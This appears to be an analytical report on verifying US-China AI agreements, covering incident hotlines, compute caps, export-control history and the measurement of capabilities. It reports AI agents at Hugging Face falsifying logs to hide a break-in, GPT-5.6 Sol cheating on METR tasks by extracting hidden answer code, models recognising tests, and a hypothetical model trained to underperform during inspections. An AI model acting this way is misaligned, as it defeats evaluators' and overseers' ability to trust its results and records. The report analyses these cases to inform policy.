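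The formal dialogue was a separate event. UDN's Chinese-language report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next session, with preparations again under way through the trade talks. It is unclear whether the session took place, and neither government appears to have published any result.

Chinese and American accounts suggest what the session was meant to cover. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, put a shared scale of risks first, because the two sides could not coordinate without agreeing on which risks are major. It then listed rules for reporting incidents, including which events to report, how fast, and what should happen to a side that failed to report them. Bessent expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China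 AI safety talks*.

### Why warnings are not arms control

Lonergan argues that people should judge the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. Both are voluntary, and neither would change the balance of AI power between the United States and China, but they might still prevent an accidental escalation.

Her argument rests on interests that the two governments share even while they compete. Both want the military advantages of AI in intelligence, planning and targeting. Both worry about its role in decisions on nuclear weapons, and in 2021 China published a paper warning that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Each government can benefit from knowing that a strange event was an accident without giving up its ambitions.

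The break-in at Hugging Face shows how the channel might help. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models took part in the break-in during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such agents had entered a Chinese power company's network instead, Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a hotline could help in such a case, although his criticism of the nuclear comparison is much broader.

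But a government can warn others only about what it knows. The agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so a company may discover an incident late or not at all. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require big AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in The Straits Times whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer the hotline.

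Critics can fairly object that none of this slows the growth of AI's capabilities, which is a serious gap if the main danger is the next generation of models. A country could report every accident promptly and still train a far more dangerous model the following month. Even the scheme that Daley examined, in which countries declare large training runs in advance, would give more notice than a hotline used after something has gone wrong.

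Supporters of the channel mostly accept this and say that governments will not agree to anything stronger for now. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the US and China allow. He believes the US is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

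Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay by Gilad Abiri, proposes extending the dialogue between the two countries to what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a shared rule on companies' behaviour, even if it set no ceiling on what they could build. Each government would again need a way to tell whether the other was enforcing the rule.

### Software that changes after an inspection

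A ban on a use is also hard to check. Lamberth and Scharre point out that if a permitted system differs from a forbidden one only in its software, a government can show inspectors the permitted version and install the other after they leave. Building another missile or enrichment plant would take far longer. Lamberth and Scharre therefore regard inspections as a weak option until somebody solves this problem.

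One possible solution they mention is to attach devices to a weapon that watch its software continuously and alert inspectors to any change. The technology needs more work, and governments would have to accept permanent monitoring of their weapons. In a crisis, an army that installed a harmless improvement might also set off an alert, and its rival might conclude that it was breaking the agreement. The other solution is to put the permitted code into hardware that nobody can rewrite. This would make cheating slower, but the army could no longer fix faults quickly.

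Another approach is to restrict conduct that outsiders can see. If two navies agreed to keep their uncrewed ships a certain distance from crewed ones, each could check compliance by watching the other's ships, without needing to read their software. An owner could still change a ship's behaviour overnight, so past compliance would be weak evidence of future compliance. But the change would violate the agreement only when the ship came too close, and the other navy would then see it.

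### The Geneva Protocol as a test

The best-known rule of this kind is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of poison gas and biological weapons in war. It has no inspectors and did not stop governments from making or storing gas. An earlier ban had covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 without technically breaking it. The protocol closed that gap with a rule any soldier could understand.

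Fear of retaliation gave the rule much of its strength. Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted it on the condition that they would no longer be bound if an enemy broke it. In the Second World War the main powers in Europe held large stocks of gas and did not use them against each other on the battlefield.

The rule gave much less protection to countries that could not retaliate. Italy, a party to the protocol, sprayed Ethiopian troops and civilians with mustard gas in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified the protocol, used gas in China from 1937. Iraq, another party, attacked Iranian forces with mustard gas and nerve agents in the 1980s. None of the three victims could retaliate with chemical weapons when the attacks began.

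Lamberth and Scharre understate the problem when they say that only pariah states have occasionally used chemical weapons since governments came to condemn them. Italy held a permanent seat on the Council of the League of Nations when it invaded Ethiopia and used gas there, and Iraq was receiving help from the United States, the Soviet Union and France while it was gassing Iranians.

Even so, outsiders could judge these cases by conduct alone. In March 1984 a team of United Nations specialists examined casualties and weapons in Iran and identified mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun, without needing to visit an Iraqi factory. Iraq still went on using gas until 1988 because no powerful government was willing to make it stop. Governments eventually decided that a ban on use was not enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bans production and possession, and it provides for inspections.

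The protocol therefore suggests that a use ban can have value without inspections, but only some uses of AI would be as easy to detect as gas. Burned lungs and chemical residue reveal a gas attack, whoever ordered it. A missile does the same damage whether an officer or a program chose the target, so a rival could not tell from the crater whether a human had been involved. An army preparing for gas warfare also has to make shells, issue masks and train its troops, which gives an enemy some chance to notice, whereas it could transfer a decision from an officer to a program with a software update.

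Retaliation would work poorly here too, because a government cannot respond to a violation it has not noticed. Rules for uncrewed ships or aircraft come closest to the conditions under which the Geneva Protocol worked, since each side can see what the other does and respond. The promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is least like those conditions. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that an adversary could observe what AI does inside a nuclear command system, so each government would have to rely on its spies or on the other's word.

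## Does a limit on computation keep its meaning over time?

The amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb has changed little in decades, so a limit in kilograms keeps most of its meaning. By contrast, the computation needed for a given AI ability falls every year, because developers keep finding better methods and data. If a treaty capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP and everyone obeyed it, the permitted models would still become more capable.

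To hold ability constant, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit:

limit after t years = original limit / r^t

Here r is the factor by which training efficiency grows each year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP must fall to 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, after three years. At sixfold a year it must fall to 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23. The last column of the table converts these limits into Nvidia H100 chips running for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

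| Yearly improvement | Limit after one year (FLOP) | Limit after three years (FLOP) | H100s needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,070 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 134 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^23 | 29 |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 |

The original limit corresponds to about 29,000 chips, which foreign intelligence agencies could probably find. They might notice 1,070 chips, but would have little hope of finding 29. Faster improvement therefore makes the limit harder to check as well as harder to keep up to date.

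### How fast the requirement falls

Nobody can observe this rate directly. Researchers infer it from models that differ in size, data, method and date all at once.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They began with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size and training data:

error = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

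N is the number of weights in the model and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the date, so that a recent model could behave like a larger, older one trained on more text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the combined yearly growth of the two factors gives the yearly saving in compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives their result as a saving of about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023, for pre-training only.

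*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures for the rate of algorithmic progress. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that it was about fourfold. Gundlach and colleagues got about threefold from the falling price of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and Gundlach's concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

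MIRI's own estimate, published in December 2025, is much higher. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes refinement after pre-training. For each score level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, the author found the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them to get the yearly saving. The median across levels was 16-fold. An average using the author's own weights was 60-fold, which would halve the compute needed for a given score every two months. The author expected about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

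A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called this an overestimate. Developers may have tuned recent models to the tests, and test questions may have leaked into the training data. Recent models also do more reasoning before they answer, so some of the computation saved in training may be used at inference instead. This last objection matters less for a treaty than for a scientific estimate of efficiency, because a limit on training runs would not cover the extra inference.

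Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates for pre-training and finds error bars that run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Trend lines fitted to record-holding models often use only a handful of models, and some imply absurd rates such as 30,000-fold. Formulas can use more models, but their results depend on their assumptions. The essay's author once used a formula that assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date, and accepts that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower than the formula's estimate.

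A simpler comparison gives a lower figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From this, Epoch AI calculates a gain of two- to fivefold a year. The essay's guess, which also allows for refinement, is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

This range is too wide for a treaty schedule. If negotiators reduced the limit threefold each year and the true rate was tenfold, the limit would be 37 times too high after three years. The opposite mistake would make it 37 times too low and prevent developers from building models that the parties had meant to allow.

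### Whether a cap would slow the gains

These estimates come from years when developers also trained much larger models. A cap would require them to stop, and efficiency might then improve more slowly.

Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's training would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain that. One likely explanation is better data, because developers once trained on raw web pages and now filter their data heavily and add text that other models wrote for training.

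The other explanation is that some methods save more computation in larger runs. In one set of experiments, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, the total efficiency gain would exceed 20,000-fold, mostly from switching to transformers and better balancing model size and data. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so this estimate extends the trend to runs 100,000 times as large.

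A more careful calculation from the same experiments puts the efficiency gain at about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10^23 operations. If efficiency gains come mainly from making runs bigger, a cap would slow the gains that weaken it. If better data matters more, a cap would help less, because developers can improve their data for a run of any size. Epoch AI thinks data better explains the past year's progress, which came without much growth in training compute.

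### Gains that a limit on training runs would miss

A limit on single training runs would not cover the extra computation a model uses at inference when it works on a problem for longer. A cap on total chips would still limit this computation, because if each answer takes a hundred times as much, the same chips can produce only a hundredth as many answers. However, the cap would only restrict how often a country could use models this way, not prevent it. A government with 50,000 H100s could still assign all of them to one military problem for a week.

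Distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on a stronger teacher model's outputs, also weakens the link between computation and ability. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the computation. If the same ratio held for today's models, a student trained with 3 × 10^24 operations could have most of the ability of a teacher trained with 10^26.

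If every country observed the same limit, it would cover the teacher model too, and distillation would mainly make permitted abilities easier to copy. The larger problem is a teacher trained before the agreement or in a country outside it. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), Anthropic told a US Senate committee in June that Alibaba had distilled its Claude models through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. That averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, so no single account needed to look unusual.

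Negotiators could count the teacher model's computation toward the student model's total, but inspectors would then have to trace where the student's training data came from. A cap on total chips would only weakly limit training, because a country could train a student with a small share of its permitted chips. The cap would still limit how many copies of the student the country could run.

A country can avoid the need for a training run altogether by downloading an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by about four months. A country that could not carry out large runs could stay about that far behind the leaders for as long as someone kept publishing such models. A limit that covered every country would restrain future open models, but existing ones would remain available. A cap on total chips would limit how many copies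 a country could run and how much it could train them further, but a few servers would be enough to run a small number of copies.

### American limits on computer exports

The United States has tried before to keep a computing threshold up to date. In the 1990s it required licences to export powerful general-purpose computers, which foreign governments could use to design weapons. It set the threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, explains that MTOPS measured a machine's theoretical speed, not its actual performance on a given task.

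*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the history of US limits on computer exports. In 1992 exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 the Commerce Department raised the threshold to 1,500. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Close partners such as Japan needed no licence, while countries such as Iran could buy essentially nothing above the threshold. For the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, the government set a lower threshold for military buyers than for civilian ones.

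| Announced | Licence required for third-tier countries above |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports seven revisions since 1993. Together they raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold in about eight years, so it more than doubled each year on average.

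The separate military threshold worked only if exporters knew who would use the machine. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Russia evaded the licensing rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for Sarov, where it conducts nuclear weapons research. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same city. In 1997 an American review found a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, and the computer went back to the United States that November. China allowed no checks on delivered machines until 1998, and in January 2002 American officials still had a backlog of about 700 inspections. By then the American government had abandoned the separate civilian and military thresholds. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) added the 28,000 figure to the regulations, along with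 45,000 for the second tier.

A 1998 law required the president to justify each increase in the threshold by examining what foreign suppliers could offer, every potential military use of the newly permitted machines, and the effect on national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that, in practice, officials had chosen a threshold of 28,000 because they expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 to be widely available by early 2001. Their report to Congress covered 22 military applications, although an earlier government-sponsored study had listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new threshold.

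GAO called the whole system ineffective because buyers could link many small, unrestricted computers into a cluster. Engineers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, two and a half times the new limit, and one research centre in India had its own cluster. Government and industry experts also considered MTOPS out of date because it depended heavily on processor clock rate and left out factors such as memory speed.

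In January 2002, the government raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, justifying the increase by predicting that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors. When GAO contacted the companies in 2002, only Unisys was making such a server. GAO blamed officials for relying on industry's claims without checking them.

The controls still had some effect. GAO's *Export Controls*, a summary of its 1998 findings, concluded that third-tier countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. A 2001 Defense Department analysis found that clusters did not match the capabilities of a single high-performance computer, but the State Department thought clustering had made effective control impossible. Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect standard was better than none and that the government could adjust it as computers improved.

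In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with the weighted teraflop. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula included short, low-precision operations, which could overstate the scientific power of cheap processors by up to a factor of two. The new formula counts only high-precision operations, in trillions per second, and multiplies the total by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, or 0.3 for other processors. The new threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations a second and any other machine at 2.5 trillion.

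The new unit identified specialised supercomputers better, but it did not end the revisions. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the government had again failed to provide everything the law required. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* records another increase, which the president reported to Congress in June 2016. According to Nvidia's specification, one H100 chip performs at least 34 trillion high-precision operations a second, so it would exceed the 2006 threshold more than tenfold even at the lower weight.

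Today's chip controls have a related weakness. Gupta and Reddie note that Chinese companies trained strong models, including Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export limits.

This history is good evidence that governments can revise a number often, but not that they would lower one. MTOPS thresholds went up because ordinary computers became faster, and exporters welcomed each increase. A limit on training computation meant to hold AI ability constant would have to go down, and each reduction would forbid something companies had been free to do. The United States also made its 2002 increase without the agreement of the other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, but the parties to a treaty would have to agree on every reduction or accept a schedule in advance.

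### The defenders' answers and their costs

The parties could write reductions into the treaty, so that the limit would fall each year unless they agreed to stop it. This would avoid yearly negotiations, but they would have to choose the rate before they knew how fast methods would improve. They could instead appoint a technical body to set the limit from recent evidence, but each government would have a reason to dispute evidence that hurt its companies.

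An automatic index would leave less room for dispute. GAO described a proposal from Sandia National Laboratory to review the market every six months and set the export threshold at a multiple of the speed of mass-produced processors. Another proposal was to control any computer fast enough to join the list of the world's 500 most powerful. Both indexes would have kept up with technology, but an official objected that the sales-based Sandia index had no connection to national security. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the European Commission amend its compute threshold to reflect the state of the art. Tracking the state of the art suits a rule meant to pick out the leading models, but a treaty meant to hold ability constant would need an index that falls. That index could be the smallest amount of computation known to produce a chosen test score, though it would be only as reliable as the test.

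A cap on total chips would cover inference and the number of running copies, and inspectors would not have to establish how many operations went into each model. But hospitals and businesses would compete with the army for the permitted chips. Efficiency gains would also weaken the cap. If training became three times as efficient in a year, 50,000 chips could then do training that takes 150,000 today. The cap could preserve a balance between two countries if both improved their methods at the same rate, but it could not stop their abilities from growing.

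The MIRI draft treaty would limit research into more efficient training, which is the most direct way to keep efficiency gains from weakening a computation limit. Inspectors would have to judge which ideas scientists may pursue, and this would block savings in money and electricity as well as dangerous abilities. The restrictions might also fail to stop the gains. If most gains come from data, governments would have to police the large industry that collects and writes training data. If most come from a few methods that work better at scale, researchers have already published the main ones.

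### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would keep computation fixed. Each year, an independent laboratory could train models with, say, 10^23 operations, using the best methods and data available, and test them on questions that developers had not seen. It could then measure how much computation the previous year's methods would need to reach the same scores. The ratio of the two amounts would directly estimate r.

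The laboratory could repeat this with smaller budgets to test whether the gains depend on scale. It could also train one set of models with outputs from stronger models and another without them, which would separate the effect of distillation from that of other improvements. A run of 10^23 operations needs only about 29 H100s for 100 days, so any government interested in such a treaty could afford the work. Part of the work would require developers to disclose how much computation they spend on refinement, because Epoch AI finds too little public data to estimate a trend.

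If r were 2 or 3 even with the best data, the parties could lower a limit of 10^26 FLOP every year for roughly five to eight years before it reached what 100 H100s can do in 100 days. If r were 10, they would have about two and a half years, less time than American and Soviet negotiators took to turn the ceilings agreed at Vladivostok into the SALT II treaty.

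## Can capabilities be measured well enough to limit them?

A falling limit on computation would need good tests, because somebody would have to show how little computation now produces a given ability. A limit on the ability itself would depend on such tests completely. To turn an AI capability into a number that rival governments would accept, negotiators would have to agree on:

- a unit;
- a test that gives a result in that unit;
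- how hard testers must try to bring out a model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation;
- how large the error is;
- how closely a second team must reproduce the result;
- how to keep the questions from the developers;
- when to replace the test, and how to compare the new one with the old;
- whether the limit applies to a bare model, a model with its tools, or the number of copies running.

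Several of these were already settled for the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, because a kiloton is the same amount of energy in Nevada as in Kazakhstan, but AI testers have had to invent their own units.

### Hours of human work as a unit

The most promising unit so far is the time horizon, which METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, used in June to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Length is measured by how long a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

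METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the results, which has this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 24 hours completes 80 per cent of 6-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 96-hour tasks. A treaty would have to specify the success rate as well as the hours, since the same model has a horizon of 24 hours at 50 per cent success and 6 hours at 80 per cent.

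Sol's result depended on how METR scored cheating, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden checks. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

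METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Scoring it as success gives more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, but it also removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

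Negotiators could pick one rule and write it down, as they did for bombers, but it would be harder to predict how far off the rule might be. Both governments could work that out in advance for bombers. Sol's highest figure is about 24 times its lowest, and the gap depends on how often a model cheats, which METR thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks can also affect. METR's usual rule may not suit a treaty either, because a model that breaks into a test's hidden files has failed the programming task but has shown an ability that a limit on hacking would be meant to cover.

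METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to advise the public, but a rival government would have trouble checking the conclusion. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A treaty's testers would need the right to report all their findings to both governments.

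### Two scores on one day

The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can affect the model's score more than moving from one generation of models to the next. This happened on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of simple turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another harness, the Provider Adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. Even with the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. If a treaty had capped scores at 50 per cent, Astra would have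 been under the limit at medium reasoning effort and over it at high effort.

OpenAI had found the same effect in the previous model, Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing these two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. These are the developer's own figures, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with them.

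Journalists then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with an official score of 7.8 per cent for Sol, although the two figures came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake. It also reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning switched off, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the standard harness. Strands Agents, which supplies harness software, claims an even larger effect, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scoring 99.95 per cent in the Strands harness against an existing score of 30.16 per cent. Strands ran this test itself and gains from the result, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

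ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score because the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. A treaty would need something closer to the Provider Adapter score, because an army would use whatever set-up worked best. But nobody can know that they have found the best set-up. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to complete the task, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or they may have used the wrong settings. Capability tests can therefore prove a violation much more easily than compliance.

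A limit would also reverse the developer's incentives. OpenAI investigated Sol's low score because it wanted a higher one. A company whose model had just scored below a legal limit would have good reason to leave the settings unchanged until the inspection was over.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether a limit covers the model alone or also the tools it uses. In another harness, which allowed it to run code, Astra wrote its own maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. An owner could get around a limit on the model alone by adding tools afterwards, but if the limit covered every possible combination of model and tools, an outside programmer could push a lawful model over it by publishing a better harness.

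A limit on each model's ability would not restrict how many copies its owner ran. If one copy needed eight H100 chips, a country with 50,000 chips could run 6,250 copies, each within the limit. Negotiators who worried about large numbers of agents working together would also need to cap chips or copies.

### Faulty questions and leaked ones

Some tests contain errors that nobody notices until models become good enough to expose them. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair faults in real software, and automatic checks then test the repairs. Developers widely used it to compare their models, but an OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that some of the checks were flawed. If a check rejects correct repairs, the model's score understates its ability. If 5 per cent of the tasks had such checks, a perfect model would score 95 per cent, and a treaty limit of 96 per cent would never restrict any model.

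Errors of this kind matter most near the top of the scale, where a treaty would probably set its limit. A few bad questions hardly change the score of a model that fails half the test, but they may be most of the questions that the strongest models still get wrong.

Test questions also have to stay secret, because developers can train on published ones, deliberately or by accident, and a high score may then reflect memory. But inspectors who test a model on its owner's computers have to send it the questions, and the owner may record them. Sol's extraction of hidden code suggests that a model could also find a test's answers without its developer's help.

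Rival governments would also have to decide who writes the secret questions. If American officials wrote them all, China could not check that they were fair. Each side could write half and then compare a model's scores on the two halves. A large difference would suggest that one set had leaked or was unusually hard. Both sides would need to keep writing new questions, because each test gives the tested side a chance to learn some of the questions used.

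### One number from many tests

When testers replace a test, they need a way to compare old results with new ones. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, which makes it the nearest thing to a single number for general AI ability. It uses a method that examiners developed for comparing pupils who sat different papers. For each model and benchmark, the index assumes that

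expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If D is 150 and a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score about 27 per cent, and one with 160 about 73 per cent. Epoch AI estimates C, D and a together by finding the values that best fit the published scores. Two models can therefore be compared even if they never took the same test, provided that other models' scores link the tests they did take.

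Only the difference between C and D affects the expected score, so the scale has no natural zero. Adding ten to every model's C and every benchmark's D would leave the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

Because the analysts estimate model scores and benchmark difficulties together, new results can change old scores. Suppose a treaty set a limit of 160 and a country's model scored 159.8. If several new models then did badly on a benchmark that this model had passed, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would rise, and the model's score might rise to 160.3, making it illegal even though its owner had done nothing.

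The parties could prevent this by fixing the benchmarks and their difficulty values when they signed the treaty. But models would soon outgrow a fixed set. On the benchmark in the example, a model with a capability of 190 should score 98.2 per cent and one with 200 should score 99.3 per cent. A few faulty questions would hide the difference.

The index also averages different skills, so a model that is excellent at chemistry and poor at hacking may get the same score as one with the opposite strengths. Researchers tracking general progress can accept that, but a treaty limit based on the index would have the same drawback as one based on perplexity.

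### Models that recognise a test

Inspectors assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Emissions tests for cars rely on the same assumption, and in 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had exploited it. The company's software detected laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A government under a capability limit could similarly train a model to perform badly whenever its input looked like an inspection.

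Models can already recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both Gemini and people did better on transcripts in which a model carries out a task with tools, the format METR uses.

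That study shows that the models could recognise tests, but not that they performed differently as a result, and the models are now old. METR reports that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment, but gives no figures. METR found Sol's misbehaviour fairly easy to see, which partly reassured it. It might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

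Inspectors could make tests look more like ordinary work, for example by building them from real customer requests. With access to the weights, they could also fine-tune a model briefly on the suspected skill. An unusually large jump in performance would suggest that the model already had the ability. But many governments would refuse access to the weights, and a jump would not show whether somebody had hidden the ability deliberately.

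### A cap of 24 hours

Suppose a treaty bans any model with a 50 per cent time horizon above 24 hours. The table applies the ban to three models. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the published estimate is at least 16 hours, with a range from 8 hours 30 minutes to 55 hours. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model, METR estimates 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

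| Model and scoring rule | Estimate (hours) | Range (hours) | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 | 1.25–5.8 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 | Probably, but the range crosses the limit |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 | 8.5–55 | Cannot tell |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out | 71 | 13–11,400 | Probably not, but the range crosses the limit |
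| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 | – | No, but the test is unreliable at this length |

The result is clear only for the weakest model. For Mythos Preview, the range is from about a third of the limit to more than twice the limit, so the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. If the accuser must show that the whole range is above 24 hours, Anthropic could keep the model even if its true horizon was 55 hours. If the owner must instead show that the whole range is below 24 hours, the treaty would ban the model even if its true horizon was 8.5 hours. Under METR's usual scoring, the second rule would also ban Sol, even though Sol's estimate is less than half the limit.

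Using the best estimate would avoid both extremes, but "at least 16 hours" is only a lower bound. METR's longest tasks take people about a day, so a 24-hour limit is at the edge of what the suite can measure. To measure a model accurately around that limit, testers need plenty of tasks that are shorter than 24 hours and plenty that are longer.

The parties could choose a limit well within the range of the existing tasks, such as four hours. Testers could apply it more reliably, but leading companies have already released models far above it. OTA, the US Congress's technology office, once proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union start with a limit on nuclear tests that they could check easily and tighten it as their instruments improved. Seismologists had the most trouble with small explosions, so the two countries could have started by banning tests above 10 kilotons, already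 far below the 150-kiloton limit, and lowered the threshold later. AI testers have the most trouble with the strongest models, so the easiest limit to check would also be the strictest, and the parties could raise it as tests improved.

### The dispute over 150 kilotons

The random error in these horizons is not much larger than the error in American estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields. In the 1980s officials often gave that error as a factor of two, meaning that the true yield would lie between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time. Expressed the same way, the error is a factor of about 2.2 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2.5 for Mythos Preview and 2.8 for Sol on METR's usual scoring. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which set the 150-kiloton limit, came into force despite errors of this size, but only 16 years after the two governments signed it.

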